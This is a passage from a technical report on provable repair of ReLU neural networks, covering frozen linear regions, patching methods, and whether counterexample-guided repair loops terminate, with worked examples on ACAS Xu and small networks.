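The ACAS Xu repair is proven to hold for infinitely many inputs, but they all lie on ten flat slices with no volume in the five-dimensional input space. Sotoudeh and Thakur also collected 5,466 counterexamples that were not in the repair set. The repair removed 5,176 of them and left 290, so the network still violated the safety property. They could not repair the network for the whole property, because the available tools could list the regions of a network this size only in one or two dimensions.

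Freezing can also exclude every repair that would work. In the ACAS Xu experiment, the linear program had a solution only for the last layer. *Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Tao, Nawas and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example. Its network has one input and outputs 0.5 everywhere on the linear region [2, 4]. The repaired output must be at most 0.4 at 2.5, at least 0.5 at 3, and at most 0.5 at 3.5. If the region is frozen, the output on it remains a straight line, so the value at 3 is the average of the values at 2.5 and 3.5. That average is at most 0.45, below the required 0.5, so no repair with frozen regions can succeed, although one that moves a region boundary between these inputs can. A loop over frozen regions would still terminate here, but its finding that no repair exists would apply only to repairs that keep the regions.

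A decoupled network is also no longer an ordinary ReLU network. Fu and Li (2021), in *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees*, object that decoupling makes the repaired function discontinuous. In one example, Sotoudeh and Thakur repair N₁ at two inputs, requiring an output between −1 and −0.8 at 0.5 and between −0.2 and 0 at 1.5. The smallest repair, Δ₂ = 0.6 and Δ₃ ≈ 1.13, makes the output jump from −1.6 to about −0.47 as x increases past 1. In a controller, a tiny change in a sensor reading could therefore change the output sharply.

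The ACAS Xu repair avoids this problem. When only the last layer differs, both copies compute the same hidden values, so the user can discard the activation copy and put the new last layer into the original network.

### Constraining the activation patterns instead

Tao and colleagues keep the ordinary architecture and do not list the regions. They divide the input set into polytopes before repair and require each polytope to lie within a single linear region of the repaired network. Region boundaries may move, as long as none cuts through a polytope.

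To enforce this, the method picks a reference point in each polytope and records its activation pattern. It then adds constraints at every vertex of the polytope. Each neuron that is on at the reference point must have an input of at least zero, and each neuron that is off must have a negative input. These constraints fix the activation pattern on the whole polytope. In the first hidden layer, each neuron's input is affine in x, so if it has the same sign at all the vertices, it has that sign throughout the polytope. The first layer's outputs are then affine on the polytope, which makes the second layer's inputs affine, and the same argument applies to each later layer. The whole network is therefore affine on the polytope, so it satisfies a linear requirement there if it satisfies it at the vertices.

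These constraints must also be linear in the unknown parameters. With the pattern fixed, they are linear if repair changes only the weights of one layer and the biases of that layer and all later ones, because no two unknowns then multiply each other. The method can change the weights of several layers by solving a sequence of linear programs.

Another requirement on the same small network shows why the pattern constraints matter. The output must be between 0 and 0.4 on [1.5, 3], and a boundary at 2 splits this interval. A repair computed only from the ends of the interval gives acceptable outputs there, 0.35 and 0.4, but gives 0.532 at 2. Tao and colleagues first change the first layer to move the boundary from 2 to 3. The network is then affine on the whole interval, and a second linear program adjusts the last layer to give 0.1 at 1.5 and 0.4 at 3.

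Freezing the regions makes the termination argument for linear models apply again. The candidate vertices belong to polytopes that the user chose in advance, so no repair can move them. The method solves a fixed number of linear programs instead of running a loop. If they all have solutions, the repaired network provably meets the requirement, and the running time is polynomial in the number of vertices.

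The method repaired the ACAS Xu network that Sotoudeh and Thakur could repair only on slices. Tao and colleagues covered the full five-dimensional input sets of five safety properties with 230 boxes and cut each box into 120 simplices, the five-dimensional counterparts of triangles. This gave 27,600 simplices with six vertices each. The repair took 102 seconds, and the repaired network satisfies all five properties, including the one that could not be achieved before.

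The repair had to cover the whole input set. In a separate experiment, Tao and colleagues repaired only 24 small boxes that contained violations. This corrected all 169,625 known counterexamples outside the boxes, but it also made the network unsafe on 0.6% of about 284 million inputs where it had been safe, or roughly 1.7 million new counterexamples. Anyone who repaired only the boxes known to contain violations would have to verify the network again and repair more boxes, so the list of boxes would no longer be fixed in advance.

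The pattern constraints can also be too strict, so the linear program may have no solution even though the network has a repair. The user can then try other reference points. In the example with inputs 2.5, 3 and 3.5, giving 2.5 the activation pattern of the point 1.5 lets a boundary pass between 2.5 and the other two inputs, and the method finds a repair.

### Patching one region at a time

Fu and Li's method, REASSURE, leaves the original weights unchanged. For each linear region that contains a violation, it adds a small ReLU network, called a patch, to the output. The patch equals an affine function on the region, which corrects the violation, and falls to zero outside the region within a distance the user can make as small as necessary. The sum is continuous and still a ReLU network, though larger.

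A linear program finds the correction. In Fu and Li's example, the network computes max(0, x₁ + 2x₂ − 1) + max(0, 2x₁ − x₂) on the unit square, and its output must be between 0 and 2. The output breaks these limits only in the region where both neurons are on, where it equals 3x₁ + x₂ − 1 and reaches 3 at the corner (1, 1). Adding 1 − x₁ − x₂ changes the output to 2x₁, which stays between 0.4 and 2 on this region. The correction printed in the paper, −x₁/2 − x₂/2, meets the upper limit but lowers the output to −0.3 at the vertex (0.2, 0.4), below the lower limit.

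A patch can create new boundaries in neighbouring regions, so the regions are not strictly frozen. But Fu and Li prove that if the patch falls off steeply enough, every region that met the specification before the patch still meets it afterwards, including those that earlier patches repaired. This guarantee serves the same purpose as freezing the regions.

A repair loop built on this method would terminate because each round reduces the number of unrepaired regions by one. Each counterexample lies in a region of the original network that contains violations and has no patch yet, and the next patch repairs that whole region. The argument counts regions instead of vertices. It works with an early-exit verifier as well as an optimal one, because it does not matter which point of the region the verifier returns.

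Fu and Li tested REASSURE on HCAS, a simplified version of ACAS Xu with three inputs. The network was supposed to advise a strong right turn when an intruder approached from the left, but 87 linear regions contained violations. REASSURE repaired all of them in 2.5 seconds, and the network's accuracy fell from 97.9% to 97.8%. A decoupled repair of the first hidden layer also fixed all 87 regions but reduced accuracy to 85.6%. When Fu and Li repaired only 50 of the regions, the decoupled repair damaged 8% of the correct regions in the mirror-image situation, with the intruder on the right, while REASSURE damaged none.

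However, Tao and colleagues report that REASSURE, despite its guarantee, can return an incorrect network when two different requirements apply to the same region or to two regions that share a boundary. The termination argument above can therefore be relied on only for a single requirement.

The size of the patched network is a more serious obstacle. In the HCAS experiment, each patch added 66 parameters on average to a network of about 3,000, so 87 patches nearly tripled its size. Tao and colleagues patched 500 regions of an MNIST network, and it grew from 150,210 parameters to about 318 million. Classifying one image then took a minute. The patches also had no effect on similar images outside the patched regions. A loop that needed millions of patches would end in theory but would produce a network too large to run.

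*PRUNE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same construction to make a network misclassify a training example whose owner has asked for its deletion. The patch changes the network only in the linear region around that example.

### A repair loop that uses frozen regions

*REGLO* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) implements a loop over frozen regions. It considers requirements that two inputs differing only by a permitted perturbation have outputs that differ by at most ε. If a pair violates this, then at some point between the two inputs the network's gradient is larger than ε divided by the diameter of the set of permitted perturbations. Because the gradient of a ReLU network is constant on each linear region, REGLO can look for violating pairs by searching for regions whose gradient exceeds this threshold.

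A mixed-integer program, which is a linear program with yes-or-no variables for the neurons, finds the steepest region. The method adds a constraint that excludes this region's activation pattern and solves the program again, repeating these steps until no remaining region exceeds the threshold. It then computes the smallest change to the last layer's weights that makes all the listed regions robust.

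That change may make other regions steeper, so the search has to start again. But the loop must end, because changing the last layer does not move any region and every region on the list remains a constraint. Each further round must therefore add at least one new region, and there are finitely many. The repair step always has a solution, since setting all the last-layer weights to zero makes the output constant and so robust, though useless.

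Fu and colleagues say the method is sound and complete for piecewise linear networks. But their published algorithm limits the number of rounds and regions, and the termination argument applies only if these limits are high enough.

### Bounds in place of regions

Some recent methods do not use the regions. Ma, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks*, repair classifiers that treat people differently because of a protected attribute such as gender. For each biased example, the repaired network must make the same decision for every similar input. Inputs are similar if they differ only in the protected attributes or, under a looser definition, also slightly in the others.

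ProF first uses gradient descent on the earlier layers to make the last hidden layer respond more similarly to a set of similar inputs. It then freezes those layers and computes bounds on the hidden layer's outputs over the whole set. Finally, it uses a mixed-integer program to change the last layer so that the decision is the same for all values within the bounds. Any solution proves fairness for the whole set, however many linear regions the set crosses.

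The bounds may include hidden values that no input produces, so the solver may change the network more than necessary or miss a repair that exists. In one of the paper's examples, simple interval bounds allow an output as low as −1.8, although the network's true minimum is −0.6. ProF reduces this problem by using tighter bounds that depend on the input. Its proof covers only the neighbourhoods of the examples it repaired. Elsewhere the evidence is statistical, with unfairness falling by about 93% on average over the full input space.

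A grid can also replace the regions. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (2026) repairs barrier certificates, functions that prove a controlled system never enters an unsafe state. It changes only the last layer of a certificate and imposes the conditions at finitely many grid points. A limit on how fast the functions can change (a Lipschitz constant) then extends the guarantee to the states in between. This gives a finite list of constraints without a repair loop, and the number of constraints depends on the grid spacing.

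A repair method that doesn't use regions, bounds or a grid can usually guarantee correct behavior only on the inputs it was given. *Provable Repair of Vision Transformers* (Nawas, Tao and Thakur) guarantees that a vision transformer, which is not piecewise linear, classifies a finite set of images correctly. *Repairing Neural Networks for Safety in Robotic Systems using Predictive Models* (Majd, Clark and colleagues, 2024) changes several layers of a robot's controller at once and stops when the controller is safe on every training sample. In a simulated hospital, this raised the share of collision-free samples on test runs from 74.4% to 97.8%. Majd and colleagues suggest checking a wider range of situations with a verification tool and adding any violations to the training samples. That would turn their method into a repair loop in which every region boundary can move.

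## Retraining moves the regions: how the argument fails

Freezing the regions guarantees termination, but it rules out some repairs, and many tools retrain the whole network instead. Every region boundary can then move between verifications, so the four-premise argument no longer limits the number of rounds. The loop can run forever even for a network with one input and three hidden neurons on a bounded input set, if the objective is chosen to make this happen.

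### One weight with two effects

In the network N₁ from the first section, the hidden neuron h₃ outputs max(0, x − 1). Sotoudeh and Thakur change only its input weight, from 1 to 2. The neuron then outputs max(0, 2x − 1), so it switches on at 0.5 instead of 1. The linear regions change from [−1, 0], [0, 1] and [1, 2] to [−1, 0], [0, 0.5] and [0.5, 2]. The output on the last region also changes, from −1 to x − 1. Sotoudeh and Thakur call this coupling, meaning that the same weights control both where the regions are and what the network computes on them.

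Sotoudeh and Thakur describe coupling as a computational problem. At the input 0.75, for example, raising the weight has no effect until the weight reaches 4/3, because h₃ is off below that value. Beyond 4/3, the output rises linearly with the weight. A linear program cannot represent this change of behavior, so they decouple the network before repairing it.

Coupling is also a problem for termination. If the weight is w, h₃ switches on at 1/w. As w rises from 1 to 2, this boundary moves from 1 down to 0.5, so every point in that range is a vertex for some w.

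A repair of N₁ shows what can go wrong. (This run and the three-neuron example below are original to this report.) The output must again lie between −0.8 and −0.4 on [0.5, 1.5]. Repair may change only w, and J is the size of the change, |w − 1|. A solution exists at w = 1.25, where the output falls from −0.5 at 0.5 to −0.8 at 0.8 and then rises to −0.625 at 1.5.

The loop approaches this solution without reaching it. In the first round w is 1, and the verifier returns, say, x = 1, where the output is −1. The smallest weight that raises this output to −0.8 is 1.2. But this weight moves the boundary to about 0.833, where the output is about −0.833, which is still too low. Removing this counterexample raises w to 1.24 and moves the boundary to about 0.806, where the output is about −0.806, so the next round raises w to 1.248.

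Each round fixes the old counterexample and divides the distance between w and 1.25 by five, but the distance never becomes zero. Whenever 1 ≤ w < 1.25, the output at the boundary is −1/w, which is below −0.8. The decoupled version of the same network needed at most five verifications because its boundary stayed at 1.

### Finitely many patterns, infinitely many vertices

The fourth premise fails because each choice of parameters has its own finite list of vertices, and no single finite list covers them all.

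With n input variables, a vertex is a point where n flat surfaces meet. Each surface is either a side of the input set or a boundary on which some neuron's input is zero. For a fixed activation pattern, the vertex is the solution of n linear equations whose coefficients are determined by the parameters. There are finitely many ways to choose a pattern and n surfaces, but each choice describes a point that moves as the parameters change. For example, the input at which h₃ switches on in N₁ can be any point between 0.5 and 1.

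*Neural Characteristic Activation Analysis and Geometric Parameterization for ReLU Networks* (Chen and Ge, 2023) gives a formula for where a boundary in the first hidden layer lies. A neuron with weights w and bias b switches where w·x + b = 0, and the point of this boundary nearest the origin is −bw/‖w‖², where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector. Changing b slides the boundary without turning it, while changing w can also turn it. Chen and Ge prove that a weight change about as large as w can turn the boundary by any angle up to 180 degrees, so when w is small, a tiny change is enough. In their simulations with two inputs, a change of 0.001 could move a boundary drastically.

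A boundary in a later layer also depends on the weights of all earlier layers, and it can bend wherever it crosses one of their boundaries.

After a counterexample xᵢ is found at a vertex, the removal step adds the constraint g(θ, xᵢ) ≥ 0. This applies to the fixed point xᵢ, so once retraining moves the vertex, the constraint no longer ensures that the network is correct at the vertex. If the regions were frozen, the vertex would stay at xᵢ and the constraint would still cover it.

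Because retraining moves the regions, the termination proofs of Boetius and colleagues do not extend to networks with hidden layers. But the failure of one method of proof does not show that the loop can run forever, which would require an example.

### Unbounded inputs

Boetius and colleagues provide such examples for specifications with unbounded input sets. The simplest has one input x, which may be any real number, and one parameter θ. The network has two outputs,

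max(0, −θ) and max(0, θ − x),

which must add up to at least 1 for every x. The objective J is the first output, which is zero whenever θ is zero or positive.

In the first round, removal has no constraints and may return θ = 0. Both outputs are then zero for every x ≥ 0, so the verifier may return x = 0. To remove this counterexample, θ must be at least 1 or at most −1. The objective favors positive values, so removal may return θ = 1. But both outputs are then zero for every x ≥ 1, so the verifier may return x = 1. The next parameter is at least 2, and so on.

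Boetius and colleagues prove that every run behaves this way. Each new counterexample is at least as large as the current θ, and each new θ exceeds all earlier counterexamples by at least 1, so both grow without bound. The input line has the same two activation patterns in every round, and only the boundary between them moves.

The problem has a solution at θ = −1, where the first output is 1 for every input, so the specification holds. This is also the best repair, but the loop moves further from it in every round.

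A second example has two parameters and the outputs max(0, θ₁θ₂) and max(0, θ₁x + θ₂). Setting θ₁ to −1 turns it into the first example, so the loop can again run forever. The loop can also stop, because θ₁ = 0 with θ₂ at least 1 removes every counterexample at once. Boetius and colleagues therefore claim only that termination is not guaranteed. They add that gradient-based tools could not remove even the first counterexample, because the satisfaction value is flat around the worst inputs and gives no direction for improvement.

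The product θ₁θ₂ does not occur in a standard network. Boetius and colleagues also give an example with a standard fully connected architecture, but in that example repair can change only one bias. Neither example shows what happens when repair can change every parameter of a standard network.

Practical specifications have bounded input sets, so their counterexamples cannot diverge to infinity. Boetius and colleagues say that this makes their construction difficult to adapt. However, an infinite sequence of counterexamples can also converge to a point inside a bounded set, as it does to 0.8 in the run on N₁. That run changes only one weight, so a tool that could change the others might terminate. The next example can be extended to cover every parameter.

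### A three-neuron network on a bounded interval

The input x lies between 0 and 1, and the network's output must be at least zero. The output, which is also the satisfaction value, is

g(t, x) = |x − t| − ½·max(0, 1 − t).

For now, t is the only parameter. The objective is J = |t − ¼|, the distance from the original value t = ¼.

This is a ReLU network with three hidden neurons, two of which produce |x − t| as in the two-neuron example from the second section. Its output bias is zero, and its other parameters are as follows:

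| Neuron | Input weight | Bias | Output weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −t | 1 |
| 2 | −1 | t | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 − t | −½ |

The biases are tied, which means that all three depend on t and cannot change independently.

The function |x − t| has a kink at x = t, where it is zero. For t between 0 and 1, the network's output is lowest at the kink, where it equals −½(1 − t). When t is below 1, this value is negative and the kink is the only worst input. At t = 1, the third neuron outputs zero and the network meets the specification. The network also meets the specification when t is above 1 or at most −1, but t = 1 is the closest such value to ¼.

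When the verifier returns x, the constraint g(t, x) ≥ 0 holds if t is at least (1 + 2x)/3 or at most 2x − 1. The first counterexample is x = ¼, so t must be at least ½ or at most −½. Since ½ is closer to ¼, removal returns t = ½. The kink also moves to ½ and becomes the next counterexample.

| Round | t | Counterexample | Satisfaction value there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 | −3/8 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | −1/4 |
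| 3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | −1/6 |
| 4 | 7/9 | 7/9 | −1/9 |
| 5 | 23/27 | 23/27 | −2/27 |

Write t_N for the parameter after N counterexamples, so that t₀ = ¼. The values of t excluded by the constraints form overlapping intervals, which together cover everything between −½ and t_N. The point t_N is less than ¾ away from ¼, while −½ is exactly ¾ away, so removal always chooses t_N. The next parameter is t_{N+1} = (1 + 2t_N)/3, so the distance to 1 shrinks by a third in each round:

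1 − t_N = ¾·(2/3)^N.

This is positive for every N, so the network violates the specification in every round and the loop never stops. In round 20 the worst violation is only about 0.00017.

Three of the four premises hold in every round. The kink divides [0, 1] into two linear regions with the same two activation patterns, the worst input is a vertex, and no removed counterexample returns. The fourth premise, that the list of vertices is fixed, fails because retraining moves the kink each time.

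If the removal step could impose the requirement at the kink, wherever the kink moved, it would have to satisfy −½(1 − t) ≥ 0. It would find t = 1 immediately, and the problem would disappear. The loop instead imposes the requirement at all the kink's previous positions.

The loop may also terminate if the removal step is less thorough. Boetius and colleagues allow removal to return a local minimiser, a point that is better than its neighbours but perhaps not the best overall. After the first counterexample, t = −½ is such a point. If removal returns it, the verifier finds the counterexample x = 0, and removal can then return t = −1. This value meets the specification, so the loop stops in the third round, but t = −1 is further from the original parameter than t = 1.

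### Freeing all ten parameters

The network has three input weights, three hidden biases, three output weights and one output bias. Suppose repair may now change all ten independently. Let t stand for the bias of the second neuron, and let S be the sum of the absolute differences between the other nine parameters and their tied values for this t. For example, the bias of the third neuron contributes its distance from 1 − t. The new objective is

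J = |t − ¼| + 20·S.

The extra term penalizes breaking the ties so heavily that counterexample removal never breaks them, and the loop produces exactly the same sequence as before.

To prove this, suppose the verifier has returned t₀, …, t_{N−1}. The tied network with t = t_N satisfies all the constraints, and its objective value is t_N − ¼, which is less than ¾. Any other network with an objective value no larger than this must have t between −½ and 1, and S below 3/80. In the first round there are no constraints, and only the original network has an objective value of zero.

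A Lipschitz estimate bounds how much the output can change when the parameters change by a given amount. For t in this range, no neuron of the tied network outputs more than 1.5 on [0, 1], so changing an output weight by δ changes the network's output by at most 1.5δ. The output weights stay below 1.04 in absolute value, so changing an input weight or a hidden bias by δ changes the output by at most 1.04δ. Changing the output bias by δ changes the output by δ. The rival's output therefore differs from g(t, x) by at most 1.5S at every input.

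There are now three cases.

- If t is at least t_N, the first term of J is at least t_N − ¼. The rival can match the tied network's cost only if t = t_N and S = 0, which makes it the same network.
- If t is at least ¼ but less than t_N, the tied network with this t violates one of the old constraints by at least 0.3(t_N − t). Breaking the ties can make up for at most 1.5S of this, so t_N − t is at most 5S. The rival saves no more than 5S on the first term and pays 20S on the second.
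- If t is less than ¼, the first counterexample is enough. There g(t, ¼) = −½(t + ½), so t + ½ can be at most 3S. The first term is then at least ¾ − 3S, and the total cost is at least ¾ + 17S, which is more than t_N − ¼.

The 0.3 in the second case comes from the violations at the two terms of the sequence on either side of t. Let t lie between t_k and t_{k+1}, and let u = t_{k+1} − t. The violation at t_k is 1.5u. If t_{k+1} is also an old counterexample, the violation there is ½(1 − t) − u. When u is at least (1 − t)/5, the first violation is at least 0.3(1 − t). When u is smaller, the second violation exceeds 0.3(1 − t). Either way, the larger violation is more than 0.3(t_N − t), because t_N is below 1. If t_{k+1} is t_N itself, the violation at t_k is 1.5(t_N − t), which also exceeds 0.3(t_N − t).

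So the tied network is the only global minimiser in every round. The same proof works for any penalty weight above 5, not just 20.

This example meets the conditions that the unbounded examples do not. The architecture is standard, the input set is a bounded interval, the requirement is linear, the verifier is optimal, and repair may change every parameter. Boetius and colleagues allow J to be any function of the parameters, so under their definition counterexample-guided repair is not guaranteed to terminate on bounded input sets.

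### How much depends on the objective

The objective in this example is convex and is a true distance between the new and original parameters, but it weights changes very unevenly. Shifting the three biases together, so that they stay tied, counts as a distance equal to the change in t. Changing any single parameter by the same amount counts as at least 20 times that distance.

The same network is easy to repair if J is a more ordinary distance, the plain sum of the absolute changes to all ten parameters. The repairs that remove the first counterexample and minimize J either raise the output bias by 3/8 or divide this increase among the output bias and the biases of the first two neurons. Each of these repairs makes the output nonnegative on the whole interval, so the second verification succeeds. If only the output bias changes, the new output is |x − ¼|.

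The example therefore shows that no theorem can guarantee termination for every objective, but it does not show whether repair terminates with ordinary training losses such as mean squared error or cross-entropy. The example also assumes exact arithmetic and a removal step that always finds the global minimum. A margin or rounding changes the outcome, as the next section explains.

### The bounded case since 2023

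Boetius and colleagues put a question mark in their 2023 table of results for networks with bounded input sets. In the conference talk on the paper, they acknowledged that their theory does not yet address the main application, but reported that they had not observed non-termination in their experiments.

No later publication appears to have settled the question. *Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics* (2024) repeats that the loop has no general guarantee of termination, but adds that the loop has succeeded in repairing neural networks and other models. In November 2026, Kresse and colleagues still cited the 2023 paper for the lack of a guarantee.

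The ten-parameter example shows that the answer is no for objectives in general, so a positive result would have to restrict the objective, the network or the removal step. For instance, it might cover only networks repaired with a standard training loss, or only removal by gradient descent from the previous parameters. Boetius and colleagues list finding sufficient conditions for termination that are closer to real network repair as a goal for future work.

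### How far regions move during training

If retraining barely moved the regions in practice, the frozen-region argument might still be a good approximation. The evidence on how far they move is mixed, and most of it comes from networks trained from scratch.

Patel and Montúfar (2024), in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, describe two training regimes. In the lazy regime, where a linear approximation in the parameters describes training well, the regions hardly change. In the active regime, the regions move significantly. Patel and Montúfar say that developing a theory of this movement is an outstanding challenge even for shallow networks.

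In *Affine Geometry of Gaussian ReLU Networks via Conditional Kac-Rice Formulas*, Özkan and Hirsch (2026) measured how training affects networks that classify breast tumours as malignant or benign from 30 features. They drew straight lines between cases outside the training data and counted how often a neuron switched on or off along each line. They repeated this with 5 random initialisations for each of 10 divisions of the data.

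In networks with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, a line between two malignant cases crossed about 46 boundaries before training, and a line between a malignant and a benign case crossed about 71. Training reduced the number of crossings by an average of 24% between malignant cases and 22% between benign cases, but increased it by 19% between cases of different classes. The number fell by only 4% along lines between random points unrelated to the data.

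The changes were larger in deeper layers. For networks with three hidden layers, the average changes were:

| Line between | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two malignant cases | −7.7% | −27.1% | −48.5% |
| Two benign cases | −7.6% | −26.1% | −45.1% |
| A malignant and a benign case | +7.6% | +10.1% | +30.5% |
| Two random points | 0.0% | −10.4% | −17.7% |

These figures probably understate the movement, because a boundary can slide along a line without changing the number of crossings. Even that movement matters for termination, because it creates a new vertex.

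Repair starts from a network that has already been trained, so the later stages of training may be a better guide. In *Regime Change Hypothesis*, Pérez-Corral, Fernández-Hernández and colleagues (2026) tracked 18 combinations of model and dataset. After every batch of training data, they recorded how much the weights had changed and what fraction of neurons had switched on or off for a fixed set of inputs. In 17 of the 18 combinations, the activation patterns settled earlier than the weights. The exception was a small fully connected network trained on MNIST digits. The researchers scaled each kind of change to its own range and found that, on average, the cumulative change in the weights was 3.85 times that in the patterns. Because of this scaling, the ratio describes when the changes happened, not how far any boundary moved.

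Pérez-Corral and colleagues also prove that, for almost every network and almost every input, a small enough change in the parameters leaves the input's activation pattern unchanged. The exceptions are the inputs on region boundaries. The result therefore does not support the frozen-region argument when the worst counterexample is a vertex inside the input set, because such a vertex lies on a boundary. In the three-neuron example, every counterexample lies on a boundary.

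Activation patterns can also keep changing late in training. In *A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data*, Nguyen, Yadav and colleagues (2026) trained a network with 16 hidden neurons to tell the digits 3 and 5 apart, and the patterns of some images were still switching near the end. The paper also analyses a network with two hidden neurons, trained by gradient descent with a standard classification loss on the points −1 and 1 in one class and 0 in the other. If the run stays in the part of parameter space that contains all perfect classifiers, both kinks converge to 0 as the number of steps goes to infinity. This is a single training run rather than a repair loop, but it shows that an ordinary loss can also make region boundaries approach their final position in the limit.

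Fine-tuning a pretrained model is closer to repair. *Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs* (2025) compares the activation patterns of language models from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Phi-3.5 families before and after fine-tuning on a particular subject, and finds only small differences in every layer. These models are not plain ReLU networks, so their activation patterns do not define linear regions in the same sense, and the result is at most an analogy.

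None of these studies follows the regions through a repair loop. A study that did so and found very little movement would still not prove that the loop stops. In the three-neuron example, the boundary moves by 1/4 after the first round, then 1/6, then 1/9, and its total movement never reaches 3/4. The regions converge, but the loop runs forever. The finiteness argument would apply only if the boundaries stopped moving completely after some round, which would fix the list of vertices from then on.

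## Termination arguments that do not count regions

The three-neuron network from the previous section has two linear regions in every round, yet the repair loop never stops. A finite number of regions therefore does not guarantee termination when retraining can move them. Most of the available arguments instead limit either the inputs that the verifier can return or the parameters that the removal step can choose. One leaves out the loop and addresses only whether a repair exists.

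### Finitely many inputs or candidates

The simplest argument comes from program synthesis. *Combinatorial Sketching for Finite Programs* (Solar-Lezama, Tancau and colleagues, 2006) describes SKETCH, a language in which a programmer leaves holes in a program and a tool searches for the bits that fill them, using the same kind of counterexample-guided loop. A program that reads m bits has only 2^m inputs, so the loop ends after at most 2^m counterexamples.

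The same counting argument applies to candidates. A counterexample permanently rules out the candidate that failed on it, so M candidates can fail at most M times. Jha and Seshia (2014) state in *Are There Good Mistakes?* that synthesis is guaranteed to terminate when the set of candidate programs is finite but may not terminate when it is infinite.

Counting candidates is more useful for network repair because it places no condition on the inputs. If a tool chooses every parameter from a finite grid, the loop terminates even though the inputs are real numbers and each repair moves the regions. Suppose that t in the three-neuron example must be a multiple of 0.01. Removal then rounds each new value up to the next multiple, and t takes the values 0.25, 0.50, 0.67, 0.78, 0.86, 0.91, 0.94, 0.96, 0.98, 0.99 and 1. The loop reaches the exact solution after ten removals, or eleven if removal first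 tries −0.5, which is equally far from the original value. Counting candidates guarantees only that the loop ends within 150 removals. Removal never moves t by more than 0.75, because t = 1 is a valid repair at that distance, and this leaves 151 candidates, of which 150 can fail.

The gap between the bound and the actual number of rounds can be much larger. In one SKETCH benchmark, the tool fills in lookup tables for an error-detecting code with 32 input bits, and so about 4.3 billion possible inputs. It finished after 511 rounds. Solar-Lezama and colleagues found that the number of rounds grew roughly in line with the number of unknown bits, not the number of inputs. However, *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* (2015) proves that synthesis over finite domains is still NP-hard for a large class of techniques that learn from examples.

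### Rounding in floating-point arithmetic

Computers store inputs and parameters as floating-point numbers, of which there are finitely many, so every repair problem on a real machine has a finite domain. A loop that never repeats a counterexample must therefore stop.

The resulting bound is too large to be useful in practice. There are about 4.6 × 10¹⁸ double-precision numbers between 0 and 1, so a network with five inputs in this range has about 2 × 10⁹³ possible input vectors. At a billion rounds per second, the loop could take more than 10⁷⁶ years to go through them.

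Rounding can nevertheless stop a particular loop early. In the three-neuron example, the distance from t to 1 shrinks by a third each round, and the largest double-precision number below 1 is about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ away from it. If removal always returns the smallest double-precision number that satisfies the constraints, t reaches 1 after about 90 rounds.

Termination here depends on the direction of rounding. Suppose removal computes the exact solution and rounds it to the nearest double-precision number. Once t is the last number below 1, the next exact solution lies a third of the way from t to 1, so rounding returns the same t. The verifier then finds the same counterexample in every iteration, with a violation of about 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁷, and the loop runs forever. Rounding therefore violates the third premise of the original argument, that a removed counterexample cannot return.

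*Delta-Decision Procedures for Exists-Forall Problems over the Reals* (Kong, Solar-Lezama and Gao, 2018) explains that counterexample-guided loops make progress by never proposing the same solution twice, but that numerical sensitivity makes it hard to control real numbers precisely enough to ensure this.

### A margin that keeps counterexamples apart

In the original example, the counterexamples cluster near 1. A margin prevents this by requiring the removal step to achieve g(θ, xᵢ) ≥ ε at every old counterexample xᵢ, for some fixed ε > 0. The verifier still looks for an input where g is negative.

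Suppose the verifier returns a new counterexample x. The current parameters θ satisfy g(θ, xᵢ) ≥ ε for every earlier counterexample xᵢ, but g(θ, x) < 0, so the satisfaction value g is more than ε lower at x than at any xᵢ. Suppose also that g is K-Lipschitz in x, which means that its value changes by at most K times the distance between two inputs. Distance here is the largest difference in any single input variable. Then x is more than ε/K from every earlier counterexample, so all the counterexamples in a run are more than ε/K apart.

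Only finitely many such points fit into a bounded set. Let the input set be the unit box, with n variables between 0 and 1, and write r for ε/K. Centre a small cube with sides of length r on each counterexample. The cubes do not overlap, because their centres are more than r apart. They all fit inside a box with sides of length 1 + r, since a cube can stick out by at most r/2 on each side. The large box has volume (1 + r)ⁿ and each cube has volume rⁿ, so the number of counterexamples is at most

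(1 + r)ⁿ / rⁿ = (1 + K/ε)ⁿ.

This derivation does not use the linear regions, which can move in every round. The verifier can return any counterexample, so an early-exit verifier is enough.

The slope of the three-neuron network is always 1 or −1, so K = 1. With ε = 0.01, the bound is 101 counterexamples, but the run needs ten. The first nine removals raise t to about 0.99997, which is slightly too low. The tenth raises it to about 1.00997, and the next verification succeeds. The last two counterexamples are 0.010015 apart, barely more than the guaranteed minimum of 0.01.

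| Margin ε | Bound on counterexamples | Counterexamples found | Final t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11 | 4 | 1.0185 |
| 0.01 | 101 | 10 | 1.0100 |
| 0.001 | 1,001 | 15 | 1.0004 |

The repair is no longer optimal, since the best solution without a margin is t = 1. But its objective value is no higher than that of the best repair with a margin of ε on the whole input set, because that repair also satisfies all the constraints collected so far. For ε = 0.01, the best repair with this margin is t = 1.01.

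### When a margin is not enough

The input set must be bounded. In the unbounded example by Boetius and colleagues, the counterexamples are at least 1 apart even without a margin, but infinitely many of them fit on the line.

The constant K must also hold for every network the loop produces, and retraining can make a network steeper. Consider a network with output s·|x − t| − 1 on inputs from 0 to 1, where repair may choose any positive s and any t between 0 and 1. The output must be at least zero, but it is always −1 at x = t, so no repair exists. Yet removal can fix any finite list of counterexamples by placing t away from them and making s large enough. The loop therefore runs forever, with or without a margin, while the slope s grows without limit.

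Limiting the weights solves this problem. In a ReLU network, each layer can multiply the distance between two inputs by at most the largest sum of absolute weights going into any one of its neurons. Multiplying these sums across all layers, and then by the Lipschitz constant of the satisfaction value as a function of the output, gives a valid K. In the example, limiting s to 100 gives K = 100, and with ε = 0.01 there can be at most 10,001 counterexamples. The loop then stops because a removal problem has no solution.

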